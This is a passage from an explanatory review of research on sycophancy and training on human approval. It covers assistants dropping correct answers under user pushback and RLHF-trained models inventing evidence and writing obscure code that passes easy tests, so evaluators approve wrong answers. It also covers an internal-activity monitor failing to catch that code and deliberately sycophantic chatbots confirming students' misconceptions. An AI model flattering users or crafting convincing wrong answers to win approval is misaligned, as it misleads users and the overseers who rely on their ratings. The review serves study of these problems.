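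Part of this effect doesn't depend on anyone endorsing an answer. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" also made assistants more likely to answer B, with between a third and three quarters of the effect of a user insisting that the answer was B.

When a user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that could be tested mostly kept their answer. The released assistants gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user instead named a wrong alternative, models trained beyond the base stage switched to it in 61–100% of cases.

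This habit of giving in therefore comes from later training, but not necessarily from training on preferences, since it had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in one family of models, while in another it kept growing. The study doesn't identify which examples or methods caused it, and its results come from small models answering with a single letter.

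Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a model that agrees with a false claim may be giving too much weight to new information, rather than trying to please the user. They tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on questions the models could answer correctly. A false claim from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, changed the models' answers far more often than the same claim from the user.

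They also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, which is evidence against the idea that the models agree only when they expect that the user will see the answer. Approval may still have played a part in training, because a habit that earned approval then could persist when no user will see the answer. The models also followed unsupported claims more often when they came from the user than from a neutral third party.

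In two small open models, the researchers then removed 1,000 weights that seemed to support sycophancy. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and these models have billions of them. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also became less willing to accept correct information from credible sources. At least in these models, the two behaviours depend partly on the same weights.

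These findings concern factual claims and may not apply to the flattery and emotional validation in the GPT-4o episode, because different kinds of sycophancy may have different causes. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent evidence that the mechanism behind factual sycophancy also produces excessive praise. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found that three proposed kinds of sycophancy, studied across 948 situations, produced similar text but looked clearly different inside the model.

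### How well do current assistants correct mistakes?

In June 2026, Anthropic said that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. But the new model was slightly more likely to be a "wet blanket", meaning too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

The amount of progress also depends on how researchers define sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five main ways of measuring it and criticised the field for not studying how people perceive assistants' answers. An assistant can pass a test by including a correction that users overlook or misunderstand.

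*Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) tested how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, responded to false statements in five languages. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student or professor asked for search terms or papers about it, as if it were true.

The models generally pushed back less when the user asked for resources than when the user asked whether the statement was true, so they didn't always challenge statements they could identify as false. When users asked for resources, 65.3% of answers contained some pushback. Typically, fewer than half of those plainly called the statement false, while the rest only hinted at a problem, for instance by calling the statement an oversimplification. In 29.4% of all answers to requests for resources, the model both affirmed the statement and pushed back, usually affirming it first.

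The researchers then asked 300 English, German and Chinese speakers to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading an answer. Among English and German speakers, only plain refutations reliably lowered the ratings. After a plain refutation, participants called the statement inaccurate in 46.7% of English ratings and 43.8% of German ones, compared with about 29% in both languages after indirect pushback. Among Chinese speakers, only answers that affirmed the statement before pushing back indirectly had a significant corrective effect.

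The participants were paid crowd workers, not students asking their own questions, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary use. But the answers averaged almost 47 lines, and the pushback often took up only two or three of them, so anyone could easily miss it.

The study also tested a simple remedy, making each answer begin with "Wait a minute". This increased pushback, in some models to the level they reached when asked directly whether a statement was true. However, it also made some models object to correct statements.

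### When users are right

Developers who ignored users' feedback to avoid sycophancy would lose useful information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much corrections typed during a conversation help. They inserted errors, such as a reversed condition in code, into answers to difficult coding, maths and logic questions. A model then tried to improve each answer, with or without simulated feedback explaining how to fix it.

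| Setting | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Smaller | 26% | 53% |

Even telling the models only that the answer was wrong raised the success rate on inserted errors by about 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one. This feedback is similar in form to the "Are you sure?" challenge. A model that never reconsidered its answer would not make these improvements.

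In some real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem only when it had the user's feedback, but a strong AI judge preferred the fixed answer in just 34% of these cases. The judge tended to favour changes in style over changes in substance, and models were worse at judging fixes they couldn't find themselves. Replacing users with AI judges could therefore discard the information that the models lack.

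A typed correction can explain what went wrong, so the results don't show that thumbs ratings are equally useful. The simulated feedback on inserted errors was correct by design. For the real conversations, the researchers used a model to select feedback that should apply to anyone asking the same question, which excluded about half of the feedback. On those conversations, their automated check of whether a revision had worked agreed only weakly with human judgements. They tested feedback on individual answers, not as training data, though they expect the benefit to carry over to training.

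Whether an assistant should change its answer depends partly on how reliable it is compared with the user. Suppose users object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, an answer that draws an objection has a 40% chance of being wrong. The assistant should check the answer but has no reason yet to abandon it. If the assistant is right only 70% of the time, the chance rises to 72%, and the user is probably right.

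The tests described above separate these situations poorly. Yao and colleagues counted how often models abandoned correct answers, so giving in was always a mistake. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also included cases in which the model was wrong and the user's suggestion was right, and half of the suggestions in their test were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of all suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. This makes Opus look much less sycophantic, but it adopted only 27% of the correct suggestions that came from a credible source, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

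## Does training on approval make wrong answers harder to catch?

Many raters have no opinion about the right answer beforehand and judge an answer by how convincing it is. Training a model on their approval could make its answers more convincing without making them more accurate, so its mistakes would be harder to notice.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one setting, people approved 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. But a later re-examination found serious problems with how the researchers had trained the model, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first seemed.

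### Story questions and programming problems

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Readers with no time limit had already established the correct answers. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it produced the right output for every test input, of which each problem had 34 on average.

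The researchers trained two small open models to imitate good answers, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they compared two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments like those in the task. The other was more general and was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies to their own prompts.

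For programming, the researchers didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few easy tests, 2.4 per program on average. The rule agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between people).

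The researchers then asked people to judge answers from before and after the reinforcement learning, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a reading passage. They could see the passage, but the average passage would take about 15 minutes to read. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

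| Task and reward signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's summary gives the rises in the last column as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. In both cases, people approved wrong answers about 60% more often than before. The comparison includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

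Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses these results, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the general reward model, while approval rose by 9.4 points.

A rise like this makes approval much less informative. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and evaluators approve 70% of the right ones. If they also approve 41% of the wrong ones, an approved answer has a 63% chance of being right. If they approve 65% of the wrong ones, the chance falls to 52%, barely above the 50% chance for an answer picked at random.

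The evaluators' error rate on the reading questions was already above 40% before the training on approval. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have produced an error rate of about 50%. The results therefore describe people who were struggling with the task, as raters may well be when they have three minutes and a long document.

Wen and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced the result. The programming result is the weakest statistically (p = 0.049) because it comes from only ten people. Evaluators did not put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes for reading answers both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on programs afterwards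 (558 seconds against 540).

In another version of the experiment, the researchers rewarded the models only for correct answers. The models became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward signals caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### How the wrong answers changed

Models invented evidence for wrong answers both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators noticed. In one example, the question was whether redirecting funds to open-access journals would improve publications or increase publishers' funds. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer with general claims about publishers' income. After training, it defended the same answer with made-up passages full of growth rates and sums of money, and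 an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

Training also made the arguments more consistent. The untrained model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other, which made the mistake easy to spot. The trained model's arguments more often supported the same answer throughout, and their reasoning errors were subtler. Evaluators became more likely to approve wrong answers with complete confidence.

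Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, its wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though the model had never seen them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem. The program the model wrote for that problem before training passed 58.3%, but the evaluator could easily find its mistake.

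The trained model's programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which divide a program into smaller named parts, and more complicated loops and conditions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, which these programs tended to pass. The programs also had fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first, such as reading an item past the end of a list.

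Automatically checking the models' internal activity didn't solve the problem. Other researchers had developed such a check, which almost perfectly recognised faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code. A modified version also worked well on that model, but did little better than chance on the models from this experiment.

### A reward model without the story

Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry", with the U for "unintended", because they meant to study what happens under standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the training was standard. They inspected the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the story. Each received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so neither could check whether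 a quotation was real or an answer was correct.

The model answering the questions didn't receive the full stories either. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), but the code cut each one to fit a limit of 482. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that about 86–88% did not.

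The problem became apparent because models trained with the original code gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. With no way to find the right answer to most questions, a model could earn more reward only by writing a more convincing argument.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the answering model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts. The new model also had to explain its reasoning before choosing an answer, and the reward model could see which quotations matched the story exactly. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment.

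These changes happened together, so the researchers also tested the new model and instructions with the shortened stories, again withholding the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that the improvement required access to the story. With the original code, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but this time it did not. This partly contradicts their claim that the missing information alone caused the fall, since the information was still missing in this test.

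The rerun covers only one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They cite a tight computing budget, since each run needed eight specialised processors for about three days. They therefore know that the new model was right 72% of the time, but not how often people would have approved its mistakes, which could be easier or harder to catch than before.

A version posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 includes a reply from authors on the original paper. They say the reward models' flaws were part of the design, meant to imitate human judges who don't have time to check a long article. They still consider the effect on human evaluators unintended, because they neither told the models to deceive anyone nor directly rewarded deception. They also say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that the largest companies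 may be able to avoid it but many others may not.

Chandna and colleagues object that judges in the earlier research cited for this design had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or a debate between two models. They also say the paper never mentions that the story was missing. An appendix lists the inputs for the reward models and for the reinforcement learning, and the story isn't among them. But the paper doesn't discuss the omission, and a reader could easily assume that a model answering questions about a story had received all of it.

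### When being right earns nothing

The experiment still illustrates an incentive that neither side disputes. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a convincing argument and, if it can check the answer, 4 more points for a correct answer. An answering model that has the whole story can learn to be right 90% of the time, while a model without the whole story can only guess between two answers.

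If the answering model and the reward model both have the story, learning to find the right answer adds 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points on average. If the reward model lacks the story, a right answer earns nothing extra. If the answering model lacks the story, training can't make its answers right more often. In either of these last two cases, a convincing argument still adds 1 point, so training can only make the answering model more persuasive. In the original reading task, both models usually lacked the information they needed.

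The incentive to persuade remains when both have the full story, because a convincing argument still adds a point. But being right adds more, and correct answers are often more convincing because they are easier to support with real quotations. This may be why accuracy improved so much in the rerun.

The re-examination casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers this much harder to catch. A developer who wanted accurate answers about documents would normally try to give the model the documents. Chandna and colleagues think the problems probably inflated the effect considerably. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that misleading behaviour has occurred in real products trained on users' feedback. But they distinguish those products from models trained on the judgements of paid annotators, which the experiment was meant to represent.

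The programming result is less affected. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions, while the large majority of stories lost essential information. The code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. In the forum version, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming effect, but they didn't rerun that experiment.

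However, the programming experiment is also further from ordinary RLHF, because its reward came from a fixed rule rather than a model trained on human judgements. Any program that passed two easy tests earned the full reward, however badly it did on the others, so it isn't surprising that the trained model's programs passed easy tests. They also passed new tests written by evaluators, which is stronger evidence because it shows that a weakness in the reward signal can mislead people who check work in a similar way.

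*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of language models' disregard for truth, reports that the share of a model's answers receiving the highest satisfaction rating rose sharply after RLHF, to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. This supports the idea that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls, but the study counted misleading language, not how often people failed to notice it.

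### Lay and expert ratings of the same answers

Wen and colleagues could compare people's verdicts with known correct answers. Medical and personal advice often has no answer key, so researchers compare laypeople's ratings with experts' instead. If experts notice problems that laypeople miss, training a model on lay approval does little to discourage those problems.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, asked 300 people to rate medical answers. Doctors had written some of the answers for an online health service. A language model had written the rest, and physicians had labelled those as high or low in accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated the model's accurate answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors', and its inaccurate answers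 about the same as the doctors'.

A smaller study used more recent chatbots. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate 90 answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to questions that patients had posted online. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots, giving ChatGPT the highest scores for accuracy and completeness and the lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three about equally well.

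Some of this difference may arise because physicians rated medical qualities such as accuracy, while laypeople rated how trustworthy, clear and useful the answers were. Claude's answers were also limited to 300 tokens, which may have lowered its score for completeness. Laypeople tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them more accurate. But they found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete, so a reward for clarity could discourage some of the best medical answers.

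*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examined chatbot advice for people whose abusers use technology to harass or control them. Participants rated how confident they felt about following the advice and how difficult it would be. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between answers experts considered perfect and answers in which experts found a fault. They did rate one chatbot clearly lower for confidence, so they weren't approving everything.

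Laypeople may miss problems in an answer even when told what to look for. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether raters would notice "endorsement" in GPT-5.6's answers to people in distress. Endorsement mostly means agreeing with a user's account of why something happened or who was to blame. It is close to sycophancy, and an answer can comfort someone without it.

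The researchers gave 94 laypeople a list of such behaviours and asked them to mark which ones each answer contained. About three laypeople rated each answer, and two raters with clinical training independently marked many of the same answers. The lay majority caught 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had identified. When both trained raters marked endorsement as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. The lay majority was therefore more likely to miss endorsement that was present than to report it when it was absent.

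The 60% figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 42–75%, and the trained raters often disagreed with each other about endorsement. But both raters had noticed all 30 instances, which were probably clearer than average, so laypeople might do worse on the rest.

The study also shows why an overall rating may not reveal the problem. GPT-5.6 endorsed users' accounts more often when the researchers told it to answer as a close friend than as a therapist, yet laypeople rated the two versions almost equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A user's account may be correct, so endorsing it isn't always wrong, and the participants were judging advice to other people. But training on helpfulness ratings would do little to favor the version that questions a doubtful account.

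Laypeople and beginners sometimes catch mistakes. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of expertise compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 real questions about medication. The beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers and the expert in 56%. The evaluators often disagreed about which answers contained errors, but all three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. A large enough difference in quality may therefore be visible without much expertise.

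None of these studies trained a model on the lay ratings it collected. They show which mistakes such training could fail to penalise, but not how much more common or convincing those mistakes would become.

### What makes a wrong answer convincing

The best evidence about surface features concerns length. In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024), people estimated how likely a model's answers were to be correct. They tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

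Length can also be useful. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, finds that AI answers to medical questions tend to be longer than physicians' answers, and that patients often appreciate the detail. A rater may prefer the longer of two answers because it is more informative, so developers can't fix the problem just by penalising length.

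Reward models can learn a preference for longer answers from raters. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* identifies length as a particularly important superficial feature that models can exploit to earn a higher reward. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers trained a model on a reward learned from users' votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the model produced longer answers of lower quality.

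The evidence on confidence and fluency is less direct. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive. In their own reading task, the more convincing arguments were more consistent and contained more plausible evidence, but these features varied together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Clear writing can help an argument win approval, but in programming, less readable code was harder to reject, since unclear code can make mistakes difficult to find.

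Wording can also make people's judgements more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues adjusted explanations to reflect how confident the model was in each answer. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence moved closer to the model's. But if raters prefer answers that sound certain, further training on their approval could remove this wording.

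## Does contact with the agent correct the observer's mistakes or entrench them?

Most of the research described so far treats the observer's beliefs as fixed while the agent learns, but people also learn from the agents they watch and use. A robot that moves consistently or explains its plans may correct someone's mistaken beliefs about it. A chatbot that agrees with a mistaken user may preserve or strengthen the mistake, which could make that user's next round of feedback worse.

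### Learning how a robot moves

The simplest way to correct observers' mistakes is to let them watch the robot. *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) tested this with HERB, the two-armed robot from the pair's work on legible motion. They showed 25 people 13 videos of HERB reaching for a bottle at different places on a table, starting with the simplest reaches, and told them to try to learn how it moved.

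Before and after the videos, each person described how they expected the arm to move in six situations. For each situation, they then watched three possible movements and picked the one that matched their expectation. They picked HERB's actual movement 62% of the time before the videos and 77% afterwards, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Accuracy reached 84% in situations that had also appeared in the videos. It didn't improve for bottle positions at the limits of the task, which the videos had left out.

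Dragan and Srinivasa then made HERB move less naturally, using its shoulder more and its wrist less, which is the opposite of how people reach. A new group of 24 people improved from 34% to 48% after watching 13 videos. Some tests included the more natural movement from the first experiment as one of the three options. In those tests, even after the videos, people picked that movement 48% of the time and HERB's actual movement only 43% of the time. Groups that watched 21 or 29 videos did no better, and the group that watched 29 did worse.

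Familiarity can also make people too confident, though the evidence for this is tentative. In another experiment, 16 people stood beside the real robot, as close as they could while still feeling sure that its arm wouldn't hit them. After watching the videos, they stood about 19 cm closer. Their average distance was now close to the safe one, but half of them stood too near. The rise in the number of people standing too near fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

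These experiments gave people favourable conditions for learning, with one type of task and a series of well-chosen examples. Dragan and Srinivasa also note that the first test may have shown people what to look for in the videos, which would exaggerate the benefit. In ordinary use, people may never see the example that would correct them. Shaheen and colleagues note that cautious users may prevent themselves from seeing the evidence they need. For example, someone who thinks a cliff edge is slippery may always keep the robot away from it.

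### Showing a teacher what the robot has learned

A person teaching a robot can misjudge how much it has understood. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang et al., 2019) studies a robot that signals its understanding during the lesson. The person teaches it to sort objects into bins by demonstrating where each one goes. When they pick up an object, the robot indicates which bin it expects them to use, more slowly when it is less confident.

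The researchers first tested the idea online with 87 people and a virtual learner. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. Some learners began with no preference between possible rules, and others with a strong bias towards the nearest bin. A third type had no information about shape, so it could never learn the rule for the outer ring.

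Each teacher taught a learner without signals and then one with them. Afterwards, they estimated how well the learner understood each rule. Their error was this estimate minus the learner's actual performance, so a teacher who estimated 90% for a learner that performed at 40% would be off by 50 points.

| Type of learner | Effect of signals on teachers' estimates | Effect of signals on the learner's performance |
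|---|---|---|
| No initial preference | More accurate for both rules | No significant change |
| Biased towards the nearest bin | No significant change | Better |
| No information about shape | More accurate for the outer ring | Worse |

People could see from the signals where the biased learner was going wrong, and they demonstrated more objects from the outer ring. They did the same with the learner that lacked information about shape, giving it more examples than they had without signals, but the extra effort was wasted. They kept teaching the outer-ring rule until they realised that this learner couldn't learn it. The signals eventually corrected their understanding of the learner, which would help them decide whether to give it such a task again.

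The session with signals always came second, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The researchers tried to limit this by giving everyone a practice task and a quiz on the rules beforehand.

People also have to understand the signal. In a second study, 17 students taught a real robot that turned its head towards the bin it expected them to use. Nobody told the students what this movement meant. Nine worked out that the robot's gaze showed what it believed about the rule. The others thought it was looking at where the object had come from, or nodding to show that it had understood. The signals improved the robot's learning only when its teacher had interpreted them correctly. Almost nobody noticed that the speed of its head movements varied with its confidence.

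### Explaining only what the observer needs to know

A robot can also tell people directly what they have wrong. In model reconciliation, the robot compares its own model of the task with the person's and looks for facts that would make its plan look sensible. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call an explanation complete if, once the person has updated their model,

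cost of the robot's plan = lowest cost of any plan

where both costs come from the person's updated model. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of facts that achieves this.

In the parcel example, a robot that takes the back corridor has to mention that the front corridor and the lobby are both slow. If the receptionist also wrongly believes that the lift is broken, the robot can leave that mistake uncorrected, because it doesn't affect this plan.

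The robot could instead list every difference between the two models, but this might bury the relevant facts. Or it could mention only the differences that concern the actions in its plan, which shows that the plan will work but not that it is the best one.

A minimal explanation can also fail once the robot explains something else. Suppose the receptionist wrongly believes that the lift is broken and that a passage upstairs is open. The robot then explains another delivery by mentioning that the lift works. The receptionist may now think that the lift and the passage would have been a quicker route for the first parcel, because nobody has told them that the passage is locked. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore describe a fourth kind of explanation, the smallest one that stays valid whatever the robot explains afterwards.

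To see whether people explain plans in this way, the researchers had 22 participants play the part of the robot. Each annotated a teammate's outdated map to convince the teammate that 12 planned routes were correct and as short as possible. Participants who were not told to be brief mostly marked every difference between the maps, while those asked to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Some participants also added written comments comparing the route with alternatives. Both groups were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

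The researchers then tested how well people understood such explanations, in the mock rescue with 27 participants described earlier. People who asked for an explanation usually then judged the route correctly. They could also generally tell when an explanation showed only that a route would work, not that it was the best. Most of them strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased during the study.

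These results show that people can use a short list of corrections, but the setting made correction easy. The researchers had supplied the wrong maps, so the robot's model of each person's beliefs was exact, and nobody had a reason to defend a map they had just received. People also had to ask for an explanation, which someone who is confidently wrong may not do. They seemed to fall into two groups, one of which asked much more readily than the other. Giving raters accurate information before they judge anything would remove the need to ask, and Dandekar and colleagues' priming experiment might lead to a way of doing this.

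### A chatbot that confirms misconceptions

In all these attempts at correction, the agent's behaviour gives people accurate information. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an assistant confirms people's mistakes instead. They recruited 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning and asked them to improve two programs that trained faulty models. Each program contained four planted errors, such as training data with ten times as many examples of one category as of the other.

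Every participant used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, and the researchers varied the order and the pairing. For both chatbots, another language model with access to the solutions identified any misconceptions in the participant's question and passed them to the chatbot. The researchers told only the highly sycophantic chatbot to support the participant's beliefs. In tests before the study, an AI judge compared the chatbots' answers to 80 questions that contained misconceptions. It found the highly sycophantic chatbot more validating 90% of the time and the other more accurate 68% of the time. The two performed similarly on questions without misconceptions.

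Participants examined the program and wrote down what they thought was wrong with it. They then rated 12 statements, such as "the data loading code contains a misstep", from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). After 10 to 15 minutes with the chatbot, they rated the same statements again.

The researchers scored these beliefs in two ways. One score counts how many of the 12 beliefs are correct. The other averages people's confidence, counting it as positive when the belief is correct and negative when it is wrong. If someone's confidence in a false belief falls from 80 points to 10, the first score doesn't change, but the belief's contribution to the second rises by 70 points.

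After adjustment for people's initial beliefs and other factors, confidence-weighted accuracy was an estimated 21.6 points lower with the sycophantic chatbot, though the gap was smaller for people who often used chatbots. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots (p = 0.62).

The gap arose because the less sycophantic chatbot significantly improved beliefs that had started out wrong (p = 0.028), while the sycophantic one did not (p = 0.77). Neither significantly changed beliefs that were already correct. These results mostly show that sycophancy failed to correct misconceptions, although Bo and colleagues say it can reinforce them. They found no significant evidence that people came away with worse beliefs than they started with.

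The effect on people's work was much larger. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement in the model's F1 score each participant achieved. The F1 score combines how many of the cases of interest a model finds with how many of its detections are right.

| Result | Highly sycophantic chatbot | Less sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible improvement achieved | 4.8% | 49.3% |
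| Share of working time spent over-relying on the chatbot | 47.4% | 3% |

The improvement with the sycophantic chatbot was not significantly different from zero. Misconceptions appeared in about the same proportion of questions to each chatbot, and people followed advice from both about equally often. But the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more often useless. One participant asked it a misguided question, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm the idea, and spent several exchanges trying to make the code run. The participant later said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

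The over-reliance figures are less informative than the performance figures, because a chatbot built to confirm mistakes would almost inevitably score higher on over-reliance. The researchers counted a stretch of work as over-reliance when a person asked a misguided question, the chatbot confirmed the mistake and the person acted on it.

Few participants noticed the sycophancy. When interviewers asked about differences between the chatbots, seven of the 24 described something related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot being more agreeable. Five noticed other differences, such as formatting, and 12 noticed none. Some blamed themselves for the sycophantic chatbot's answers. One thought they had done worse because they had asked irrelevant questions, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they had not asked for any.

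Participants rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. But they rated the less sycophantic one higher for helping them consider alternatives, and felt their model had improved more with it. A developer who asked only about helpfulness would have missed a tenfold difference in results.

A misconception can directly affect ratings. One participant told the less sycophantic chatbot that their model wasn't overfitting (fitting its training examples so closely that it did badly on new ones). The chatbot correctly disagreed, but the participant ignored its advice and later gave it a low rating for reliability because they still believed the chatbot was wrong.

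The study deliberately created a strong contrast. Ordinary chatbots don't have a hidden component with access to the solutions, and the researchers encouraged people to state their hypotheses, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more mistakes to confirm. The sessions were also short, and all the participants attended the same university. The study is good evidence that agreement can mislead novices, but not of how much it harms them when they use their usual chatbots.

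### Do users prefer an assistant that agrees with them?

Several larger studies suggest that users often prefer assistants that agree with them to ones that correct them, which would mean that their ratings reward agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, whether they considered hypothetical situations or talked to a chatbot themselves. They also considered the sycophantic model more capable and more moral.

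In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled assistants about a personal matter. One assistant agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, compared with the 33% expected if people had no preference. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice.

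People who prefer agreement don't necessarily think it gives them better information. In another of the five studies, 391 people rated either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. The sycophantic one scored higher for emotional support and for making people feel valued, but the two scored about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. A single thumbs-up would combine these judgements, so a reward model trained on it would have no data on whether the user had felt understood or had learned something.

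*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one left with its default behaviour. Naveed and Fain first tested how accurate each version remained when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. In a separate study, 200 people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated that version on five-point scales.

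| Version | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| Default | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

People found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and trusted it less than the default version. Its average rating for respect was 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. But extra sycophancy didn't significantly raise ratings above those of the default version, which already agreed with users' stated views 72–80% of the time. There may be a limit to how much approval a model can gain by agreeing more.

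Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so they didn't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. Their instructions also affected the assistants' tone, so people may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed with them rather than the disagreement itself. If so, developers could get people to like accurate assistants more by making their corrections more tactful.

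### Does agreement strengthen beliefs?

Naveed and Fain cite two earlier experiments in which agreement did strengthen people's views. In one, sycophantic AI made people more confident in their own position in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. In the other, political conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

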